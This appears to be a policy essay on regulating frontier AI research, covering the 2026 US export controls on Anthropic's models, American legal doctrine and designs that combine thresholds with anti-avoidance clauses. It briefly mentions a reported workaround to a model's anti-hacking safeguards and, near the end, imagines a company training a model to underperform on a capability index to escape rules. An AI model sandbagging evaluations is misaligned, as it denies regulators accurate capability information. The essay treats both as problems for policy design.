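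The US government has already stopped the use of frontier models at short notice. On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5, a public version of its Mythos model with added safeguards against hacking. According to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a person close to the company told Reuters that the government had tested the model and approved its release. Three days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The requirement applied worldwide and covered Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched off both models for everybody.

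Lutnick explained in his letter that officials feared military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models. The government believed someone had found a way around the safeguards meant to stop people from using Fable to find software vulnerabilities. Anthropic replied that this method had revealed only minor flaws that other public models could also find. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government to lift the restrictions.

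The order's legal basis was new. The department relied on a 2018 law about exports of emerging technologies and on rules against supplying foreign military intelligence. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the department had never before treated a model itself as a controlled technology. The department had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely was not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give it power over remote access, which suggests that some legislators thought it lacked that power. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the government's fear a factual basis. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

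On June 26 Lutnick exempted Anthropic's foreign staff and a list of approved organisations from the controls on Mythos 5. Four days later he withdrew all the controls, after Anthropic added safeguards, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*. The episode lasted 18 days. An official later told Congress that no other agencies had reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to (S&P Global, 2026).

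An agency with broad discretion had thus reacted to an unexpected problem faster than a legislature could have written a rule, and it may have got better safeguards as a result. But neither Anthropic nor its competitors could have known beforehand what would trigger such an order. At the time, the government published neither the letter nor its reasons. Explaining the weakness in public could have helped attackers, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* points out that the government could have ended much of the speculation by describing the threat, what a company had to do about it, and whether other models might face the same treatment.

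That silence was especially damaging because the government had a separate quarrel with Anthropic. Earlier in the year the company had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put it on a national security blacklist. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that this made it hard to tell a safety decision from an attempt to crush a company the administration disliked. The order may have been justified, but the government could not show that without a public standard or public reasons.

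The government's arrangements for testing new models have the same weakness. An executive order of June 2 called for a voluntary framework and said that it created no licensing requirement. Yet on June 26 OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and it waited until July for approval to launch more widely. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, reports that the administration finished the framework in early August but declined to publish it. By mid-October it was still unpublished, and Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders did not know which models it covered. PYMNTS quoted Saif Khan, a former Biden administration adviser, describing an "opaque, almost vibes-based system."

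The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning research group, accepts that the government may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model, and that another administration might have acted similarly in June. It wants Congress to grant a temporary power to restrict such models, with mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a way for Congress to overrule the president.

### What American law requires

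Several of the current bills include prison sentences, and the Constitution limits how vague a criminal law can be. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court considered a law that lengthened sentences for people with three earlier convictions for violent felonies. One clause counted as violent any crime that "presents a serious potential risk of physical injury to another". To apply it, judges had to imagine a typical version of each crime, estimate its danger, and decide how much danger was enough. The Court had repeatedly tried and failed to find a consistent method. It struck down the clause for giving people no fair notice and inviting arbitrary enforcement.

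The justices distinguished the clause from laws under which a jury considers how dangerous the defendant's actual conduct was, which they did not object to. A law against running an experiment that posed an unreasonable risk would therefore have a better chance of being upheld than one that made jurors imagine what a typical AI system of some kind could do. The bill from Sanders and Casar looks vulnerable because its comparison to human performance is open-ended.

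Older cases differ on whether a criminal law can rest on a word like "unreasonable". In 1913 the Supreme Court, in an opinion by Justice Holmes, upheld criminal penalties under the Sherman Act, even though the Act bans only "unreasonable" restraints of trade. In 1921 the Court struck down a ban on charging "unreasonable" prices for necessities. Courts tolerate more vagueness if prosecutors must prove that the defendant knew the conduct was forbidden, or if the penalty is only a fine. A company still needs some warning before it can be fined, though. In 1995 the D.C. Circuit accepted the EPA's reading of a rule on toxic waste but cancelled a $25,000 fine against General Electric, because the company could not have known that the agency would read the rule that way.

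Courts also give less weight to an agency's interpretation of the law than they used to. For forty years, federal courts accepted an agency's interpretation of an unclear law if it was reasonable. The Supreme Court ended this practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), saying that courts "must exercise their independent judgment" about what a law allows (quoted by Brookings). Justice Elena Kagan objected that judges were taking over questions that depended on expertise.

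The dispute in *Loper Bright* resembles one that could arise over embedded evaluators. Fishing boats had to carry observers to monitor the catch, and the government wanted herring boat owners to pay them up to about $710 a day. The law was unclear about whether the government could require this. If an AI law required evaluators without specifying who paid for them, the agency could no longer count on judges to accept its interpretation.

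Judges still give considerable weight to an agency's findings of fact. Congress can also expressly let an agency define a term, in which case a court mainly checks that the agency stayed within the limits Congress set. A law that let an agency decide which capabilities were "significantly greater" would therefore hold up better in court than one that left the phrase undefined.

An agency that turns a standard into a number may also lose in court, as the EPA did over its 20% limit. Congress required banks' fees on debit card payments to be reasonable and proportional to cost, and the Federal Reserve set a cap of 21 cents. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation, which opposes broad agency powers, reports that the Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court, struck down the cap in 2026. But challengers lost a 2025 case about home-made guns, in which the Supreme Court seemed to review an agency's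 authority very leniently. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Update on VanDerStok “Deference”* (2025) finds that government lawyers have begun asking other courts to do the same.

Agencies also need clearer permission from Congress for decisions of great economic and political importance. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court held that the EPA could not use a general power over power-plant emissions to move the country's electricity generation away from coal. JD Supra's *The Loper Decision & Future of AI Regulation* quotes the Court's reasoning that a decision "of such magnitude and consequence" belongs to Congress, or to an agency that Congress has clearly authorised. Halting AI research at the leading companies would very likely be such a decision. The same doctrine can restrain a president. ASAE's *For Associations, the New Era of Administrative Law Brings Opportunities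 and Risks* (2026) gives the example of *Learning Resources v. Trump*, in which the Supreme Court ruled in February 2026 that President Trump could not use an emergency law to impose tariffs.

The export controls on Anthropic took effect at once, and the government withdrew them less than three weeks later. Many lawsuits take longer than that to reach even a preliminary ruling. Before the June order, an article in Just Security predicted that courts would immediately stop any attempt to require permits for AI models without support in a statute. That may still be right about a permanent system.

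Companies might also argue that a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, are a form of speech. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers the question unsettled but recommends that any licensing law include the protections that speech would receive. The Supreme Court listed such protections in a 1965 film censorship case, where it required the censor to decide quickly, go to court to enforce a refusal, and prove that the film was unlawful. An AI agency under those rules could not leave an application unanswered for a year.

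### Does fair treatment make people comply?

These legal protections take time and money, so it matters whether they also make people more willing to obey. For *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), the psychologist Tom Tyler interviewed 1,575 people in Chicago about the police and courts, and interviewed about half of them again a year later. Those who thought the authorities treated people fairly saw the authorities as more legitimate, and those who saw them as legitimate reported breaking fewer laws. Fair treatment affected people's views of legitimacy more than whether they had won their cases.

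People who already respect the law may be more likely to think officials are fair, so interviews cannot establish that fairness causes obedience. Experiments have had mixed results. At half of 60 roadside breath-testing operations in Queensland, Australia, police followed a script that explained the purpose of the test and asked for drivers' views. Drivers at those operations thought better of the police. In a similar trial in Scotland, drivers thought slightly worse of the police. Both trials mainly measured opinions rather than later behaviour. Nagin and Telep concluded in a 2017 review, *Procedural Justice and Legal Compliance*, that fair treatment and obedience go together but that nobody had shown that one causes the other.

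Companies may respond less to fair treatment than drivers do. In *Procedural Justice and Regulatory Compliance* (1996), Makkai and Braithwaite studied inspections of Australian nursing homes and found only limited evidence that fair treatment improved compliance. A frontier AI developer has far more money at stake than a nursing home, so a fair hearing is unlikely to persuade it to give up a six-month lead.

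Fair procedure might have more effect on everyone else. Competitors may be more willing to wait if they believe the agency treats all companies alike, and employees who trust an investigator are probably more likely to report a violation. But a careful procedure will not satisfy critics who think the wrong people are in charge. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous but objects to letting the industry police itself, noting that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares.

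### Rulings on secret evidence

The best evidence in a case about AI research will often be unavailable to the public, like the material that Anthropic removed from METR's October assessment. Anthropic's fear of speeding up other developers is a better reason to withhold such material than ordinary commercial secrecy. An adjudicator who published a powerful training method to explain why it was dangerous would help every competitor use it.

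But METR wrote that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. Another group of experts might have reached a different conclusion from the same documents. Outsiders have no way to judge which conclusion was right, so they can only decide whether to trust METR.

METR had negotiated some protection against misuse of the redactions. It could disclose that Anthropic had removed material and whether its findings depended on that material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly how much they are missing. But Anthropic still decided what to remove, which in a legal case would be like letting one party edit the judgment. A law could instead have a judge or agency decide what to remove after hearing the company's reasons.

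Sometimes the company could not see the evidence against it, for example if an intelligence agency supplied it. In 2012 President Obama ordered Ralls, a company with Chinese owners, to give up wind farm projects near a US Navy site in Oregon. The D.C. Circuit held in 2014 that the government should have shown Ralls the unclassified evidence and let it respond. The court did not require the government to reveal classified material. Britain goes further in some national security cases by appointing a lawyer with security clearance, called a special advocate, who sees the secret evidence and challenges it on behalf of the person affected. After seeing it, the advocate generally cannot discuss the case with that person, who may be the only one able to explain an incriminating document.

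An AI company would usually know its own evidence, so its competitors and the public would be the ones who needed an advocate. An agency could give the complete record to a second team of evaluators, who would work separately and publish whether they agreed with the first. That would double the cost and the number of people who might leak something. After a fixed delay, the agency could also publish the evidence that had been redacted. Research methods go out of date quickly, so much of what Anthropic hid in November 2026 might be of little use to a competitor two years later, but outsiders could still use it to check METR's judgment.

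## Can a precise rule and a general standard be combined?

Many laws combine precise rules with general standards. The chemical weapons ban, for example, pairs lists of chemicals with a test of purpose, and drafters in other fields have found several other methods. Each method uses a number or a list to settle some questions and leaves the rest to an adjudicator.

### A threshold that a company can dispute

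Most risks rise gradually, as *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) points out, but a threshold divides companies sharply into two groups. The EU's AI Act reduces this problem by treating its threshold as a presumption. The Act's standard is that a model poses systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities" (European Commission, *Article 51*), and it presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has them.

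Under the procedure on the European Commission's *Article 52* page, a company must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. Companies can usually foresee this because they allocate computing power well before training starts, as a recital to the Act reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya notes. With its notice, the company may argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. If the Commission finds the arguments too weak, the model keeps its classification. The arguments must concern what the model can do, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025).

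Below 10²⁵ operations, the burden of proof shifts from the company to the Commission, which can designate a smaller model using criteria that include benchmark results, the model's autonomy and the number of its users. The company can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons. Stopping just short of the threshold benefits a company less than it would under a pure rule, but it still helps, because a busy regulator will designate few models on its own initiative.

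The regulator is likely to be busy, since the unit that evaluates models has 36 people (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The penalties are large enough to matter, at up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

The presumption also depends on a threshold that has gone out of date. The Commission can change it without a new law, and *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that France and Germany had pressed for a higher one to help local firms. *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026) reports that the Commission's priorities for 2026 included a review of the threshold but not work on the criteria for systemic risk. By April the Commission still had not committed to a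 change, although tens of models were about to cross the threshold, according to *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026). The EU amended the Act in 2026, and the European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline now shows it taking full effect in 2028, but the threshold was still 10²⁵ in the consolidated text of July 27, 2026.

A law on automated research could similarly presume that agents using more than 1,000 processor-hours a week are doing forbidden work. The company that ran the weekend search over training settings could rebut the presumption with a one-page explanation. The agent that halved the cost of training used only 50 processor-hours, so the presumption wouldn't apply, and the regulator would have to find the project and prove that it mattered.

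### A clause against avoidance

Tax authorities have long dealt with people who arrange their affairs to fall just outside a rule, like the owners in the earlier example who granted 98-year leases because the law taxed leases of 99 years. Since 2013, Britain has had a general clause against such arrangements. It applies if a tax advantage was one of the main purposes of an arrangement and entering into it "cannot reasonably be regarded as a reasonable course of action". The clause would probably apply to a 98-year lease with all the rent paid on the first day, but it would not apply to an ordinary 20-year lease, even if tax had influenced the owner's choice.

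The British tax office must prove that an arrangement is abusive and must first ask a panel of independent experts for an opinion. The panel gave its first opinion in 2017, four years after the clause took effect, on a company that had rewarded its directors with gold bullion. These safeguards protect ordinary taxpayers but make the clause slow and expensive to use.

The effect of such a clause depends heavily on the penalty. Suppose a scheme saves a company £10 million in tax and costs £1 million in fees. If the worst outcome is paying the tax after all, the scheme is worth trying unless the chance of losing exceeds 90%. Britain added a 60% penalty in 2016, which would lower that threshold to about 56%. Canada's general clause dates from 1988 and had no penalty of its own until 2024.

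The evidence of an effect on behaviour is better for narrow anti-avoidance rules than for general clauses. Many countries limit the interest a company can deduct on loans from its parent, because such loans are an easy way to move profits to low-tax countries. *The impact of thin-capitalization rules on the capital structure of multinational firms* (Buettner, Overesch, Schreiber and Wamser, 2012) found that these limits reduced internal lending. But the companies borrowed more from outside lenders instead, so some of the effect was a change in the type of debt.

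The effect of a general clause is hard to isolate because governments tend to introduce one alongside other measures. China adopted its clause in 2008, in the same law that cut the main corporate tax rate from 33% to 25%. A year after Britain's clause took effect, the tax office gained the power to demand disputed tax up front, which may have deterred more people than the clause did. Nobody has shown convincingly how much avoidance general clauses prevent, though that doesn't mean they only add uncertainty. I expect one to work better on AI companies because there are so few of them to watch.

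An AI regulator would have one disadvantage, however, because a late ruling cannot undo what an AI company has learned, whereas a tax office that wins after six years can still collect the money with interest. The interim orders described earlier would have to serve the same purpose as Britain's up-front payment.

### Safe harbours

A legislature can also keep a broad standard and describe some conduct that will always satisfy it. American copyright law leaves it unclear when a website is responsible for what its users upload. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 protects the site from damages if, among other things, it removes infringing material promptly once the copyright owner complains. The owner has to prove infringement, and the site has to prove that it met the conditions for protection.

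Websites can process millions of complaints this way without going to court. But removing a file is safer for them than defending it, so they remove lawful material too. In *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (2016), Urban, Karaganis and Schofield examined a large sample of automated requests and doubted the validity of nearly 30% of them.

A safe harbour with vague conditions also brings back the uncertainty it was meant to remove. Viacom, a media company, sued YouTube for $1 billion in 2007. Until they settled in 2014, the two companies argued over issues such as how much YouTube had to know about infringing videos to lose protection. *Interrogating LLM design under a fair learning doctrine* (2025) still favours safe harbours for companies that train models on copyrighted text, because developers could then work without a constant threat of lawsuits. It acknowledges that the 1998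 law has flaws and that rules can become obsolete quickly.

The EU's AI Act also combines a general standard with a safe harbour. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) explains that companies that follow technical standards from two European standards bodies earn a "presumption of conformity" with the Act. Those bodies missed their original deadline in 2025, and the delay was one reason the EU postponed part of the Act. Until the technical standards are written, companies have only the Act's general requirements to go by.

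A law on AI research could require "meaningful" human approval and include a safe harbour that treats thirty minutes' review of each training method as enough. Companies would then have little reason to review a method for longer, even if it obviously needed a week. The legislature could deny protection to a company that knew its review was inadequate, but someone would then have to judge what the company knew.

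### Asking first

An American taxpayer who is unsure how the law applies to a planned transaction can ask the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) for a private ruling. The applicant has to describe the facts fully, and the ruling gives no protection if the description was wrong. Fees alone can run to tens of thousands of dollars, and a ruling commonly takes several months. The IRS publishes its rulings without names, but other taxpayers cannot rely on them. It also keeps a list of questions it will not answer.

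Companies also ask the staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) for no-action letters, which state that the staff will not recommend enforcement if the company goes ahead with its plan. These letters are less secure than a tax ruling because they do not bind the commissioners or the courts. The staff can also stop writing them. In November 2025 it announced that it would not respond to most requests about leaving shareholders' proposals off the ballot that season, partly because a government shutdown had created a backlog.

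A regulator can also use rulings to favour particular companies. In 1991 and 2007, Ireland issued rulings on how Apple should calculate its taxable profits in the country. The European Commission decided in 2016 that these rulings had given Apple up to €13 billion in illegal state aid, and the EU's highest court upheld that decision in 2024. Apple's competitors had no opportunity to object because they did not know what Ireland had agreed. An AI regulator that wanted leading companies to stay in its country might also give them favourable rulings, and it would have good reasons to keep those rulings secret.

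The draft treaty's Research Controls division is the closest equivalent among current AI proposals, but *Article VIII* sets no deadline for the division to answer researchers.

### A number with a date for revision

In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to limit chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. They initially planned to halve the use of CFCs, the main such chemicals, by the end of the 1990s. The protocol requires expert panels to assess the evidence at least every four years, after which governments can tighten the limits. In 1990 they decided to eliminate CFCs by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date for richer countries to 1996.

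A change to an international agreement usually binds only the countries that ratify it. Under the protocol, an adjustment to the limit on a chemical already on the list binds every member after six months. Governments try to agree on adjustments unanimously but can outvote a minority as a last resort. Adding a new chemical still requires ratification.

A country that wants an exemption has to justify it. Richer countries were due to stop using methyl bromide, a soil pesticide, by 2005, but they could get exemptions for "critical" uses if they showed that there was no technically and economically feasible alternative. An expert committee reviewed each request. The United States obtained exemptions for 2005 equal to more than a third of its 1991 use, largely for crops such as strawberries and tomatoes. Its exemptions shrank over the following decade, and the last covered 2016. The exemptions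 delayed the end of methyl bromide use by eleven years, but they may also have kept the United States from opposing the ban.

Violations of the Montreal Protocol were easier to detect because scientists can measure ozone-destroying chemicals in the air without any government's permission. In 2018 they reported that emissions of one CFC had been rising since about 2012, and later research traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions then fell. A ban on automated AI research could not be monitored this way, because air samples cannot reveal a hidden training method.

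Four years between reviews would also be much too long for AI. Pistillo and Villalobos note that the vetoed California bill SB 1047 would have had a state agency update its computing threshold from January 2027. California's new proposal calls for quarterly adjustments. Frequent revision gives companies more chances to lobby and less time to plan. But the EU's experience with its 10²⁵ threshold suggests that a regulator free to revise a number at any time can leave it unchanged for years. The law should therefore at least require a published decision by a fixed date.

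### An illustrative clause

The clause below illustrates how some of these methods could work together. Nobody has proposed it, and the index and its numbers are invented.

A ban could combine a precise rule with a general standard. The rule would bar a developer from using a model that scores above 150 on the Agency's capability index to develop another model until 90 days after registering the model's file with the Agency. Developing a model would include writing code for it, making data for it, and proposing, running or judging experiments. The rule would not apply to testing a finished model for faults, repairing a security flaw, or monitoring other AI systems for misbehaviour. The standard would let the Agency treat it as a breach if a developer obtained the benefit of a restricted model for its research by another route during the 90 days. The Agency would have to prove the benefit,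 and the developer would have a defence if it proved that avoiding the wait was not a main purpose. A developer could ask the Agency whether planned work complies, and the Agency would have to rule within 14 days. If it did not, the developer would have to treat the work as forbidden for the rest of the 90 days.

The third paragraph divides the burden of proof because the company holds most of the evidence about its own purposes. The fourth must specify what happens if the Agency fails to answer an application. If unanswered applications were treated as approved, a company could submit hundreds and wait for the Agency to fall behind. Treating them as refused prevents this, but honest researchers are then held up by the Agency's delays.

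The clause doesn't exempt work that a person has approved. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* summarises a discussion among 76 experts, in which participants expected companies and governments to get around limits of this kind by claiming that superficial human oversight was enough. Participants also thought that any threshold for self-improvement would look arbitrary, because AI already helps to improve AI and the process is continuous. The score of 150 could be criticised as arbitrary too. It would also need regular revision, because *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) warns that a metric that works today may not work as well in a year.

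### The six cases again

Suppose a company's newest model scores 160 and is on day 40 of its wait. The table compares what the company could do with that model under the illustrative clause, the first paragraph alone, and a pure standard that forbids research posing an "unreasonable risk".

| Case | Waiting period alone | Standard alone | Illustrative clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code completion | Forbidden | Almost certainly allowed | Forbidden |
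| Search over settings | Allowed | Almost certainly allowed | Allowed |
| Writing and grading data | Forbidden | Probably allowed | Forbidden |
| Speeding up training software | Forbidden | Unclear | Forbidden |
| Safety experiments | Forbidden | Unclear | Needs a ruling |
| Methods approved in batches | Forbidden | Probably forbidden | Forbidden |

The clause settles five of the six cases without a ruling. The weekend search is legal because an engineer's short program is not a model and has no score. The clause wrongly forbids code completion, but this does little harm, since the engineer can use an older model's suggestions for another 50 days.

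The safety project needs a ruling because its agents train a stronger model, and the list in the second paragraph covers only testing, repairs and monitoring. If the company applied on the first day and the Agency approved, the project would lose 14 days instead of 90. The Agency could attach conditions, such as requiring the company to publish the method so that it gained no lead over its rivals.

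The combination therefore gives a different answer from the waiting period alone in only one of these six cases. It is more useful when a company tries to disguise what it is doing. For example, the company could lend its new model to a friendly start-up that trains no models, let the start-up's agents invent training methods, and buy the results. The first paragraph restricts only developers, so the start-up could argue that it had broken no rule. The third paragraph would let the Agency treat the purchase as a breach, and the company would have trouble explaining it as an ordinary business deal.

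A company might also train its new model to do badly on the index and score 149. The third paragraph could cover that, if the Agency found out. But a company that really stopped improving a model at 149 would have fulfilled the law's purpose, just as a French firm with 49 real employees has stayed small. *Red Teaming AI Policy* calls conduct near the border between legal avoidance and illegal evasion "avoision", and an adjudicator would have to decide which side each case was on.

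The ban doesn't cover any of the six projects if the company uses its previous model, which has finished its 90-day wait. This matters little for code completion, but the older model's agents could still halve the cost of training or invent twenty new methods every 20 hours. The third paragraph doesn't prevent this, because the first paragraph allows companies to use a model after its wait. If the Agency could punish that use as avoidance, companies could no longer rely on the 90 days. Only the pure standard could stop the older model's agents, and only if an adjudicator understood their work in time.

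### Loopholes and delay together

The strongest objection to combining the two forms is that the result can have the faults of both. Under the illustrative clause, a company can legally keep using its older model to invent training methods, which is the loophole of a precise rule. A careful company with a useful safety project has to apply for a ruling and wait, which is the delay of a standard. The third paragraph also reduces the certainty that is a rule's main attraction, because a company can fully comply with the first paragraph and still face an accusation.

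Applications could also easily overwhelm the Agency. Suppose it had 36 specialists, as many as the EU's evaluation unit, and each ruling took two of them a week. Working on nothing else, they could issue 36 rulings in 14 days. In the earlier example, five companies together made 100 decisions a day about which experiments were legal, or 1,000 in the ten working days of those two weeks. If the companies asked for rulings on just 4% of these, the Agency would receive 40 applications and miss some of its deadlines.

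The reply is that the two faults mostly affect different decisions. An engineer can usually check a model's score and registration date and get on with the work. With the costs in the earlier example, sending one decision in twenty for a ruling would raise the average cost from 0.2 units to 0.29, compared with 2.0 if every decision needed an adjudicator. The third paragraph's uncertainty mainly affects companies trying to avoid the wait, and a company with an honest doubt can ask first. A law made only of precise rules or only of general standards would also lead to arguments. Amodei wants any government power to block models to follow a well-defined process, but Lifland thinks contested judgement calls "seem intractable to avoid" because the science of risk assessment is still weak.

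I think this reply answers most of the objection, as long as the Agency has enough staff and the exempt list covers the most common safety work, so that few projects need a ruling. It doesn't answer the point about the older model. Anti-avoidance clauses and rulings can stop a company from disguising its use of its newest model, but only a longer wait or the capability freeze described earlier would do much to limit its use of the previous one.
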